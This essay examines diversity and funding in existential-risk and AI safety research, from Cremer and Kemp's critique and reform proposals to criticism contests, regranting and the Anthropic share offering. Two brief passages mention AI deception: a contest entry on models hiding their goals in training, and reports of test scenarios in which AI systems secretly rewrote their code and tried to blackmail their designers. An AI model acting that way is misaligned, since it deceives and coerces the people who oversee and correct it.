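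Zollman called the useful kind of variety "transient" because it should last long enough for people to explore and then give way to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* discusses Hong and Page's relay in these terms. But Zollman found that scientists who were both isolated and stubborn might take a very long time to agree, and Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later showed that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard.

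These arguments seem more relevant to AI risk than the theorem does. Researchers don't know which safety methods will work, and they can pursue several at once without settling their moral differences. But slower agreement could do serious harm if AI advances quickly, because the field might find the right method only after companies have built a dangerous system.

### Researchers, hypotheses and votes

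People who call for more diversity in existential risk research may want more varied researchers, more varied hypotheses, or a public vote on what to do about the risks, and each of these needs its own argument.

Cremer and Kemp say that the field's members are too similar in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and professional background, and that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. More variety in professional background would probably affect research most directly, because a volcanologist or a food supply specialist brings methods that another moral philosopher wouldn't. Philosophers from different continents might still reason alike if they trained in the same department, although people with different lives may notice different dangers.

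*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes several meanings of "diverse" and warns that confusing them leads to unjustified conclusions. If one person in a hundred holds some unusual theory of AI risk, a panel of 100 that mirrors the public would include one supporter of that theory, while a panel divided equally among five theories, including that one, would include twenty. The second panel is better for comparing theories but less fair to the public.

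Kitcher's argument supports pursuing varied hypotheses but gives no reason to hold a vote. If the public voted on which hypotheses to fund, it might back only the most popular one and undo the division of labour. The case for a vote on policy is partly moral. Cremer and Kemp argue that people who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it, and this argument would hold even if a committee of experts made slightly better predictions. Researchers can use their expertise to estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, but not to determine how much danger is acceptable in return for its benefits.

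### Expertise, scarce money and people not yet born

One objection is that expertise matters more than variety. Hong and Page's own conditions partly support it, because their solvers are all capable and never make an answer worse. Landemore replies that adding an uninformed voice will at most delay a discussion's conclusion, because good deliberation filters out bad arguments. Romaniega answers that this assumes what it is meant to prove. On a technical question, such as whether a test can detect a deceptive AI system, Romaniega is surely right. But questions about existential risk also involve politics, economics and how frightened governments behave, and a machine learning researcher may be uninformed about those.

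Another objection, familiar from the forum dispute with Cremer and Kemp, is that weak work uses up scarce money. Arithmetic like Kitcher's can show how weak is too weak. In the example above, moving three researchers to approach B raises the chance that at least one approach works only if they give B more than about a 14% chance of success. If they give it 5%, the overall chance falls to about 67%, and all ten should stay with A. A funder can therefore support an approach it considers second best without supporting a hopeless one. But it still has to judge whether an approach exceeds the threshold, and it is likely to underestimate ideas it doesn't understand.

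Some ideas may also be too dangerous to spread. One commenter on the forum gave the example of how to make biological weapons that could kill everyone. Another replied that those are instructions rather than arguments, and that "Democratising Risk" contained nothing like them. The distinction seems right in most cases, since a funder can refuse to publish instructions for making a pathogen and still pay for a paper arguing that the field has the wrong priorities.

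Hudson's objection that future generations can't take part is the hardest for supporters of public votes to answer. Some governments have tried to make up for this. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and in the Japanese town of Yahaba organisers asked some residents to plan as if they lived in 2060. Both rely on living people to guess what later ones will want. Leaving the decision to researchers has the same problem, and future generations didn't choose them either.

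### What the public wants

Cremer and Kemp expect the public to be more cautious than its leaders. They cite surveys showing little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action against climate catastrophe. They also treat the common complaint that citizens are too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops as further evidence of caution. But fear of one danger can expose people to another, as when voters reject nuclear power and their country burns coal instead. Cremer and Kemp warn about this kind of response risk elsewhere.

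More recent surveys suggest that Americans are also cautious about AI. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts. About half of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. But more than half of each group worried that the government wouldn't regulate AI enough.

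The experts Pew surveyed worked on AI in general, so the survey doesn't compare the public with existential risk researchers. If anything, the public's pessimism looks closer to the views of people who study AI catastrophe than to those of people who build AI, but the reasons may differ. The public was much more worried than the experts about losing jobs.

In its October 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 US adults more directly about the most powerful systems. Of the respondents, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and different wording might have produced a smaller majority. Polls also record people's views before they have studied a subject, unlike the deliberative assemblies that Cremer and Kemp want.

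Neither survey measured the values that Cremer and Kemp think separate the public from the field. People who oppose superhuman AI to protect their own lives, their grandchildren or trillions of people in other galaxies would all give the pollster the same answer.

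## What reforms were proposed, and which did funders adopt?

Several grantmakers responded to "Democratising Risk" by saying they wanted to fund criticism of effective altruism. Cremer then sent funders a list of proposed changes, *EA Structural Reforms*, on which Kemp had commented. Over the next few years, funders paid for criticism, let more people choose grants and looked for other donors, but they kept the final say over their money. There is little sign that they adopted some of the cheapest proposals.

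### What the critics asked for

Cremer sorted her proposals by how sure she was of them. List A, the proposals she was surest of, included legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers, a public list of each institution's funders, and detailed reports of grantmakers' conflicts of interest. She wanted someone hired full time to work out the details of these proposals and put them into practice. List B contained ideas that needed more study, such as giving journalists full access to institutions.

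One proposal on List A was that every effective altruist institution should halve its reliance on the movement's own funders within five years. A centre that got 90% of its income from them would have to cut that share to 45%. Cremer reasoned that researchers would then have to convince outsiders that their work was good and relevant. That would weaken any tendency funders have to select people who already agree with them. But outside funders have preferences too, and a government research council might push the centre towards safe, conventional projects.

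Another proposal would have made funding decisions collective, also within five years. Cremer wanted to begin with small pots of money in a "safe cause area" and try several methods. Participants would debate the options publicly and then vote, perhaps by *quadratic voting*, in which casting one vote on a question takes one credit, two votes take four and three take nine. This encourages people to cast many votes only on the questions they care about most. Experts would always take part, alongside a random sample of effective altruists or a wider group. In a parallel experiment, a random sample would review the decisions of an existing grant committee. Cremer did not propose democratising everything, though some opponents warned of the bureaucracy that would follow from doing so.

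Two months after FTX collapsed in November 2022, Cremer took her case to the general public in a Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). Months before the collapse, she had said on a podcast that the movement had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". In the article, she wanted the movement to become humbler and more decentralised, and to serve as a testing ground for new ways of making institutional decisions. The article also includes a complaint that the movement looked like "a weird ideological cartel" in which people who disagreed with the powerful were wasting their time. One forum reader liked the idea of a testing ground but thought the article contained some potshots and was no substitute for a worked-out set of reforms.

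That same month, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, proposed a much longer set of reforms in "Doing EA Better", a manifesto of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before FTX failed, and they published it anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding. They borrowed openly from Cremer and set more deadlines.

| Demand | Cremer | "Doing EA Better" |
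|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | No deadline | Within 6 months |
| List all funding sources | No deadline | Within 6 months, with amounts |
| Set up a "counter foundation" to investigate the movement | Needs study | Within 12 months, tentatively |
| Break up the big funders | No deadline | Within 3 years |
| Halve reliance on the movement's funders | Within 5 years | Within 5 years, and on tech billionaires |
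| Make funding decisions collectively | Within 5 years | Within 5 years |

The demand to break up big funding bodies comes from a list by Cremer, which *How democratic is effective altruism really* quotes. The later "EA Structural Reforms" does not include this demand.

"Doing EA Better" also distinguished "shallow" critiques, which suggest technical adjustments in the movement's own language, from "deep" ones, which suggest that its basic methods are wrong or criticise its leaders. It complained that effective altruists love shallow critiques and resist deep ones. One reader asked for a single example of a good deep critique that hadn't had a fair hearing. Others suspected a political agenda, since the manifesto recommended critics of capitalism but not critics from the right. One commenter thought a movement that adopted all the proposals would turn into ordinary left-wing environmentalism,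 which already existed and had far more money. The political objection is reasonable for parts of the manifesto, but it doesn't apply to having grantmakers declare their conflicts of interest, which conservatives and socialists can both support.

The same commenter complained that people were using FTX to argue for things that had nothing to do with it. Cremer agreed that the collapse didn't prove her proposals right. She called them standard safeguards against misconduct, meant to reduce risk rather than remove it. The fraud took place inside Bankman-Fried's companies, so a whistleblower scheme at effective altruist organisations would have helped only if someone at those organisations knew or suspected something. Cremer asked whether some leaders had shared warnings about him in private. If they had, a safe way to pass those warnings on might have helped researchers who were about to plan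 around his grants.

### Whose money is it?

The main reply to the demand for collective funding was Whitaker's *The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023). Whitaker argued that Open Philanthropy might want the community's advice, but that this gave the community no right to run the foundation. It was also unclear who would get to vote, since membership of the community could mean having read certain books, attended conferences, worked at an organisation or given a certain amount.

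Whitaker then asked how anyone could make the donors agree. Organisations could band together and refuse Open Philanthropy's grants until it gave in, but that would require tens or hundreds of people to risk their livelihoods, and would scare off new donors. Whitaker also thought that Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, made better decisions than a randomly selected group would. They had started out at GiveWell, separately from the Oxford philosophers, so replacing them with community members might make grantmaking more insular. Whitaker was willing to see more community input at EA Funds, which began as a community project.

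Whitaker is right that the money belongs to the donors, so no plan can rely on their being obliged to hand it over. But that doesn't show that collective decisions would be worse. Karnofsky and Berger surely knew more than a random effective altruist, but knowledge is a poor check on blind spots a person shares with their colleagues. The small experiments Cremer proposed could have cheaply tested whether collective decisions are worse. One thousandth of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2025 would have given an experimental panel about $350,000 to distribute.

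An employee of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, also disputed the claim about ownership. The employee argued that many effective altruists had split up the work, with some earning or raising money and others giving up lucrative careers to do research, so the researchers had earned a share of control over the money. The employee wanted to allocate that control by past achievement rather than by equal votes. Lightcone used similar reasoning to set salaries, paying people 30% less than it thought they could earn in industry.

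Other commenters replied that nobody had made such a bargain, so researchers didn't own the money. One pointed out that Moskovitz had become rich without the movement's help, whereas effective altruists had helped Bankman-Fried set up his trading firm. A bargain is more plausible in Bankman-Fried's case, but his fortune was already gone.

A commenter in the exchange made a more practical suggestion, that employers could let staff direct part of their pay package to charities of their choice, with the share rising over time. For example, a new employee on a $100,000 package would take home $80,000 and direct $20,000, and after ten years she would take home $110,000 and direct $90,000. Donors could fund this by giving more to organisations that took part. This would give hundreds of people a small say over funding without requiring any donor to hand over a foundation.

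### Nobody's job

Cremer had also taken her ideas to MacAskill. By her account, they met, and she followed up by email with steps for gathering data and testing decentralised funding. She offered to advise but recommended hiring someone else to lead the work. MacAskill replied that he was busy and would pass her suggestions to his team, and she heard nothing more. She also wrote that, after FTX's collapse, he said he had been wrong to give such measures low priority.

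A commenter on *Some important questions for the EA leadership* objected that MacAskill wasn't the chief executive of effective altruism, so it wasn't his job to impose reforms on it. MacAskill made a similar point in a post later in 2023. He wrote that no person or organisation was responsible for the whole movement, so a demand that "EA should do Y" rarely led to action unless it named someone to do it.

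He thought the movement had "the worst of both worlds", because people believed it was highly centralised and waited for the centre to act, while the people supposedly at the centre didn't think they were in charge. His own description suggests that people had reason to think the movement was centralised. Open Philanthropy allocated about 70% of the funding for building the movement. All seventeen senior figures he named, himself included, had worked at Open Philanthropy or held senior positions at Effective Ventures, the legal home of many of the movement's projects.

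MacAskill tentatively favoured decentralising the movement. He argued that a decentralised movement benefits from competition and local knowledge and is less likely to become stuck with its founders' mistakes, although a centralised one can deal with bad actors and stop projects that most people think harmful. He wanted more large donors, a new regranting programme and more people giving part of their earnings, and he planned to leave the board of Effective Ventures UK.

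MacAskill also warned that wealth is so unequal that one or two donors will probably always supply most of a movement's money. That seems true, but one organisation doesn't have to allocate it all, since a billionaire can give separate budgets to ten teams. His regranting proposal was a step in that direction, although it depended on a large donor wanting to do it.

### Paying critics

Funders found it easiest to pay for criticism. *Announcing a contest: EA Criticism and Red Teaming*, published in June 2022, announced $100,000 in prizes, with top prizes of $20,000. The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. The top prizes went to Alex Bates, for work on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations, and Jennifer Lin, for a review of Open Philanthropy's influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Lin's review therefore challenged the largest funder on a subject it cared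 about. But both entries improved the movement's calculations without asking whether it should rely on them, so they fit the "shallow" category better than the "deep" one.

*Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praised the organisers for offering good money and promising to reward entries that changed people's minds, but favoured a different kind of contest. A judge who read 170 entries found dozens of new points, although most entrants repeated old ones, some dating back to 2011. The judge acknowledged that this repetition could mean that the movement ignores its critics, that critics don't read one another, or that there are only a few popular objections to make.

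One losing entry attracted more attention later. "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest" warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harm to their career. FTX went bankrupt ten weeks after the contest's deadline. The essay was about conflicts of interest, so the judges can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing a fraud. But it was a deep critique of the movement's dependence on a donor, and a contest designed to find the movement's mistakes gave it no prize.

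In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund launched a more ambitious contest, offering up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. It published the estimates it wanted people to challenge. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15% if AI as capable as people arrived by 2070. An argument that moved this figure below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000. Open Philanthropy (2022) welcomed the contest as a sign of openness to criticism. The contest ended when FTX collapsed about seven weeks after the launch.

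Open Philanthropy then ran a successor. Open Philanthropy (2023) acknowledged that its prizes were much smaller and said it hoped they would encourage people who had started work for the Future Fund to publish it. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, it received 135 entries. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records $225,000 for six winning entries, which mostly argued that the danger was smaller or further off than the funder believed:

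- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon. If people expected AI to make them very rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be high.
- David Wheaton argued that AI systems were very unlikely to end up hiding their real goals during training.
- Alex Bates, who had also won in 2022, argued that common estimates of the risk handled uncertainty badly and so came out too high.
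- Quintin Pope, Zach Freitas-Groff and Michael Cohen won with other challenges to the case for alarm.

Winning didn't prove that an argument was correct. By October 2025, Open Philanthropy was reporting that, in artificial tests, AI systems had secretly rewritten their code and tried to blackmail their designers. Those results make Wheaton's claim less reassuring, but they don't refute it, because it was about one way for deception to arise in training.

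Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had run a tournament in which experts on existential risk and people with strong forecasting records estimated the likelihood of various dangers and then tried to persuade one another. The typical expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the typical forecaster put it at about 0.4%. The gap narrowed little after months of argument. The tournament was useful work for a funder to reward because it included people who hadn't chosen a career in the field.

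A reader asked how far the winning essays had changed Open Philanthropy's mind. The organiser answered that staff held a range of opinions and that the essays hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". The winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own views. The answer gave no figures. Under the Future Fund's rules, outsiders would have seen a probability before the contest and another after it. But those rules also gave judges a conflict of interest, because they could save their employer $500,000 by not changing their minds.

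Contests are a poor way to support sustained criticism. The 2022 contest paid an average of about $350 per entry, and the 2023 contest about $1,700. In each, more than nine in ten entrants got nothing. That suits people with a salary and some free time, but somebody who wants to spend two years examining the field's assumptions needs a grant or a job. For that reason, "Doing EA Better" proposed that institutions offer known critics a year of funding, and Cremer wanted a counter foundation with a guaranteed minimum budget.

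### Letting other people choose

Regranting means giving other people budgets to allocate on their own judgement. The Future Fund did this on a large scale in 2022, and Cremer welcomed it, though she complained that nobody seemed to be collecting data on how well it worked. "Doing EA Better" called it an admirable first step, but objected that the fund's staff picked the regrantors, most of whom shared the movement's standard views, and could still veto their grants.

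Manifund now runs a more open version of regranting. Its regrantors decide independently, anyone can read the proposals, and money can arrive within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million, and Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million, by Manifund's count. The average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. Regranting can help a person with an unusual idea get started, but it can't yet support many established research groups.

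Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has developed the most elaborate method, known as the S-process:

1. Several recommenders read the applications. Each one states how valuable the first dollars to a project would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the grant grew.
2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers.
3. Each donor states, in a similar way, how much they value following each recommender's judgement.
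4. Software uses these numbers to simulate how the money would be divided.
5. The donors look at the results, make any final adjustments and decide what to give.

An example with invented numbers shows why this differs from taking a committee's average. Suppose a donor trusts three recommenders equally and has $300,000 to give in slices of $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values each slice.

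| Use of $100,000 | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety test, first slice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Safety test, second slice | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training course, first slice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual theory, first slice | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

A committee that ranked the slices by average value would fund the safety test, then the course, then the safety test again, leaving nothing for the theory. In a simplified S-process, each recommender instead directs one slice. Ana chooses the safety test. Ben sees that the test's first slice has been funded, so he chooses the course, which he values at 5, over the test's second slice, which he values at 4. Chloe chooses the theory, which is funded because one recommender strongly supports it.

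This helps with the problem the critics raised, because a proposal no longer has to appeal to everyone. It is a weakness, though, if Ana and Ben gave the theory a zero because they thought it dangerous. They can warn Chloe during the discussion, and the donor can still step in at the end. The donor can also keep the theory from being funded by placing little value on Chloe's judgement, so the method protects unusual ideas only as far as the donor wants.

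The S-process resembles what Cremer asked for, with a stage of argument followed by something like a vote. But it does not use a random sample of the community, and the donors make the final decisions. Tallinn's fund dates from 2019, before Cremer and Kemp published their paper, so the process was not a concession to her.

Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026 by Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, also uses the S-process. Its money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. It aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year. The first round closed to applicants in August and was due to produce recommendations in October. Frequent rounds could matter as much as a broad panel, because a researcher who has to wait a year for a decision may take another job.

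Moskovitz's involvement is striking because Good Ventures had stopped funding Habryka's organisation in 2024. He may prefer a shared fund because other donors contribute and a panel evaluates the projects. If so, the fund could support some work that might otherwise lose funding because a donor values it but doesn't want to be solely responsible for it. However, he hasn't given up much control, since most of his AI safety giving still goes through Coefficient Giving.

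### Asking for more donors

In October 2025, a month before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy published an appeal for others to join it in funding AI safety. It acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share" of the money and said that others could correct their blind spots, the kind of admission critics had been asking for since 2021. As evidence, it said it had been slow to expand technical research, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making independent grants there in the meantime.

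The appeal also invited anyone who planned to give at least $250,000 a year to contact staff, who were already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Staff would suggest grants that fit the donor's interests, help evaluate them, and introduce the donor to other advisers and funds. They mostly advised donors on their own giving rather than pooling the money, because in policy work it matters who the donor is.

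Many of the funder's top grantees also wanted only a minority of their income to come from any single source. Such a limit can make outside donations work like matched ones, because each lets the funder give more. Suppose a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, which is willing to give $1 million. If other donors have given $300,000, Good Ventures can give only $300,000. Each extra dollar from other donors lets Good Ventures give another dollar, until each side has given $1 million. With a stricter limit of 40%, each outside dollar would allow about 67 cents more. Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

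These matches give smaller donors more influence over where Good Ventures' money goes, but only among groups that Good Ventures already wants to fund. It doesn't match donations to researchers whose subjects it has ruled out.

Grantees also seem to have found their target hard to reach. If every AI safety group had received less than half of its income from Good Ventures, Good Ventures would have supplied less than half of the field's income. By a rough estimate, it supplied about 58% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025, so either some large grantees were well over the limit or the field had a lot of income that the estimate left out. The title of a much-discussed forum post from December 2024 described diversification as "nearly impossible" for the movement's medium and large organisations in the short to medium term.

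Cremer proposed that institutions halve their reliance on the movement's funders within five years, which puts the deadline in about 2027. New donors wouldn't necessarily help to meet it, because she wanted institutions to win over people outside the movement. Donors who follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, for example, would make a grantee's finances safer, but no one new would evaluate its work.

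### Bigger grants and fewer signatures

In 2026, Coefficient Giving also sped up its grantmaking by shortening investigations and removing steps from the approval process. A typical grant now involves only one approver besides the investigator. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It is moving faster because, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, transformative AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and grow.

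Requiring fewer approvals can help an unusual proposal get funded, although Cremer and "Doing EA Better" called for more people to examine each decision. If each person whose agreement is needed has an independent 60% chance of liking a proposal, an investigator and one approver will both like it 36% of the time. With an investigator and three approvers, the chance that everyone agrees falls to 13%. Each additional approver may catch a bad grant, but may also reject a good, unusual one. The critics wanted both closer oversight and more unorthodox grants, and these aims conflict.

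Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Twelve days after first speaking with him, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million. A slower process might have lost someone who could bring new methods and people into the field.

Most unorthodox applicants don't have a Fields Medal, though. The funder says it removed delays "especially for grants clearly above our bar", which are the proposals its staff already agree on. It also expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The largest, $160 million for Resolution, equals 16% of a $1 billion annual budget. A mistake at that scale would cost far more than a mistaken small grant, and a single approver is less likely than several to notice it. The post doesn't say whether very large grants need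 more signatures than typical ones.

Some variety remains inside the organisation. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others are organised by subject and allow for a range of dates. The teams could back different approaches, but only within limits that the same leaders set.

### What funders left alone

Coefficient Giving has grown rather than been broken up. Moskovitz and Tuna could divide their money among independent teams without giving any of it to the community, so Whitaker's objection about ownership has little force here. A better objection is that good grantmakers are scarce. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, and several new organisations would each need their own managers, lawyers and researchers. That is a strong argument against an abrupt break-up, but a weaker one against giving a few experienced people a separate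 budget.

Effective Ventures broke itself up. In 2023 MacAskill expected about half of its projects to become independent, and that December the organisation announced plans to spin off its projects. The breakup spread control of the movement's organisations more widely, but most of them still had to raise money from the same few funders.

The apparent neglect of whistleblower protection is harder to excuse, because it would leave donors in control of their money and even people who disliked Cremer's other ideas called it worthwhile. Neither the October 2025 appeal nor the 2026 account of faster grantmaking mentions it, though individual organisations may have their own policies. A researcher who depends on one main funder especially needs an independent person to complain to, and a funder that can approve $10 million in 12 days could presumably pay for one.

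According to "Doing EA Better", the Long-Term Future Fund revealed in August 2019 that some of its grants had gone to grantmakers' housemates and personal friends. The fund promised stricter rules, but "Doing EA Better" found no public reports of conflicts of interest after that date. If there were none, the embarrassment had made the fund less open. Disclosure is more useful when decisions are faster, because a second approver with little time is less likely to ask how the first one knows the applicant.

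The manifesto went further and proposed a ban of about five years on moving between funders and the organisations they fund. In such a small field, this would exclude many of the people best qualified to judge the work. Barring grantmakers from handling applications from their recent employers would address most of the problem while excluding far fewer of them.

Funders seem not to have adopted other demands. In their accounts of their reforms, the main funders don't mention a counter foundation, a random panel to review past grants, or a lottery among proposals that pass a basic check. Nobody has shown that these would work for existential risk research, and a lottery could fund many mediocre projects. But Cremer had asked for small trials, which the funders could easily have afforded.

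## Does money from AI companies ease the problem or change it?

Shares in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its founders and many of its employees have promised much of their wealth to charity, so existential risk research could soon have thousands of new donors and depend much less on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But the source of the money could still be a problem. If researchers convinced governments that nobody should build superintelligent AI, Anthropic's shareholders could lose most of their fortunes, whereas Moskovitz, who made his at Facebook and Asana, would probably keep most of it.

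### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The table shows the value of the charitable promises at that share price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | A statement of intent |
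| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares into the fund, which it owns |
| Anthropic's match of employees' gifts | $46 billion | Promised under a company programme |
| Employees' own pledges | $20 billion | Most staff can't sell or give the bulk of their shares before spring 2027 |
| **Total** | **$248 billion** | |

The two employee figures are the least certain. The news site TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion when the shares traded at about $95.

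In its stock market filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open. The seven founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. They could give the shares away without losing control of the company. A founder who kept only 2% of their main shareholding would still help decide how to use a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

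Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October and put 5% of the company into it. The fund will probably do little for independent AI safety research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic says much of its own safety work will stay inside the company and the fund is meant for other kinds of giving, possibly including work on AI's effects on workers.

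The employee match is more likely to change the field. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee gives, on up to half of the employee's holding. For newer staff, it adds one share for each share given, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares can pledge $5 million and have Anthropic add $15 million, so charities receive $20 million, twice the value of the whole holding. About half of the staff take part, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the workforce at 5,300.

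The match covers gifts to registered charities, which US law bars from doing much lobbying. If an early employee gives $1 million to a research charity, the charity gets $4 million, but a group that mainly lobbies for a ban on superintelligence would get only $1 million from the same gift. The programme thus favours research over political campaigning by four to one, even if nobody at Anthropic opposes the campaign.

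### How much has arrived, and how much might

Hardly any of this wealth has turned into grants yet. Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. Canelakes traces the first $500,000 of the San Francisco money to a food bank and three other recipients. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of this money pays for independent research on existential risk.

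Some employees have made their pledges legally binding. Others sold shares when they had earlier chances to, and used the money to buy more of the stock that Anthropic had offered them. This could greatly increase what they give later, but it produces no grants now. Many are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor sets money aside for charity and recommends grants from it over time. US law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything in a given year.

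The OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's board and owns 26% of the company. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $850 billion earlier in 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. The foundation is expected to put $250 million toward AI safety in 2026, which is between 0.1% and 0.2% of the stake at either valuation.

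Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's money will reach AI safety. One forecaster on LessWrong guessed that the founders would spend 17% of their shares well on AI safety and that staff would spend 14% of theirs, but warned readers not to rely on the numbers. Each figure is a little over a fifth of what the forecaster expected that group to pledge. The same fraction of the $178 billion in the table that doesn't belong to the Public Benefit Fund is about $38 billion. Over ten years, that would be $3.8 billion a year, twice what all the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026.

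Even if only 5% went to AI safety, a much gloomier guess, the field would get about $900 million a year, slightly more than all funders except Coefficient Giving together expected to provide in 2026. But these sums depend on the share price, which fell from $97.17 at the end of the first day to $87.64 two trading days later. In spring 2026, before the flotation was certain, an Anthropic employee warned people not to make career decisions based on it that they couldn't easily reverse, and recalled those who had left jobs to start projects with FTX's money.

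The comparison with FTX is limited because Anthropic sells a real product, and a fall in its shares would shrink future gifts without giving anyone a claim on past ones. Transformer, a publication about AI, makes this point in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), where it also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

### Funders with shares, and staff who changed sides of the table

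The field's donors had a stake in AI companies long before the flotation. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part, according to the EA Forum's entry on the company. Tallinn hoped to make AI companies safer by using his money to "displace money that doesn't care", as he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. By 2023 he thought this plan had failed.

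Tallinn has nevertheless defended the investments. He argues that well-known founders would have found the money elsewhere, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world will need his giving most if AI advances quickly. The first reason weakens the original plan, because if other investors would have replaced him, his money may have had little effect on the company's behaviour. Tallinn accepts that investing can look like approval, and says this made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also had a chance to invest in Anthropic, declined partly because he feared it would bias what he thought and said about the company.

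Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to Pollard. This deals with the suspicion of personal gain. But the spokesperson didn't identify the nonprofit, and unless it has sold the shares, the money it can give away still rises and falls with the company's value.

People have also moved between the organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic to work on safety planning, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the dangers of more capable AI. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed that she owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI.

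Joe Carlsmith led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated the beliefs about AI behind its grants. He left in late 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. Jacob Trefethen went from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation to run its life sciences programme.

Such moves are easily explained by the small number of people with relevant experience, but they can still make a grantmaker's job awkward. Someone at Coefficient Giving who assesses a critic of Anthropic may be assessing a critic of their former manager. Coefficient Giving requires staff who investigate grants to disclose certain close relationships that could create a conflict of interest. Disclosure works well when a colleague without the conflict can take over, but it is less effective when most of the possible replacements have friends at the same company.

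### Losing the capacity to object

Effective altruists were already discussing the flotation in 2025, but they mostly talked about how to use the money. That December Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, suggested giving more money right away, since each dollar would achieve less once Anthropic's staff began to donate. In 2026 the discussion turned to independence.

An essay on the EA Forum in March 2026 described a loop in AI safety funding. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, and some went to work at AI companies. The companies became valuable, and their employees now want to give to AI safety groups, including groups that are supposed to check the companies' work. Nobody planned this, and everyone involved may be sincere.

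The essay's main claim is that a group loses its independence once its funding makes it less able to publish a finding that would hurt its funders, whether or not it ever has such a finding. An institute that depends on a drug company's money has this problem even if the drug is good and the scientists are honest. The scientists know who pays their salaries, so the company doesn't have to ask them to hold back a finding.

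A related worry is that the field will adopt Anthropic's theory of how to reduce risk. Anthropic's founders argued that a safety-minded company should build models close to the most advanced ones, because researchers need such models to study their dangers. One critic on the forum listed the assumptions that tend to come with this approach: that researchers can solve alignment within a few years if they have enough talent and money, that more capable AI helps them do it, and that technical research does more good than regulation, treaties or protest. A donor who holds these beliefs will see more value in funding a laboratory than in funding a campaign to close laboratories.

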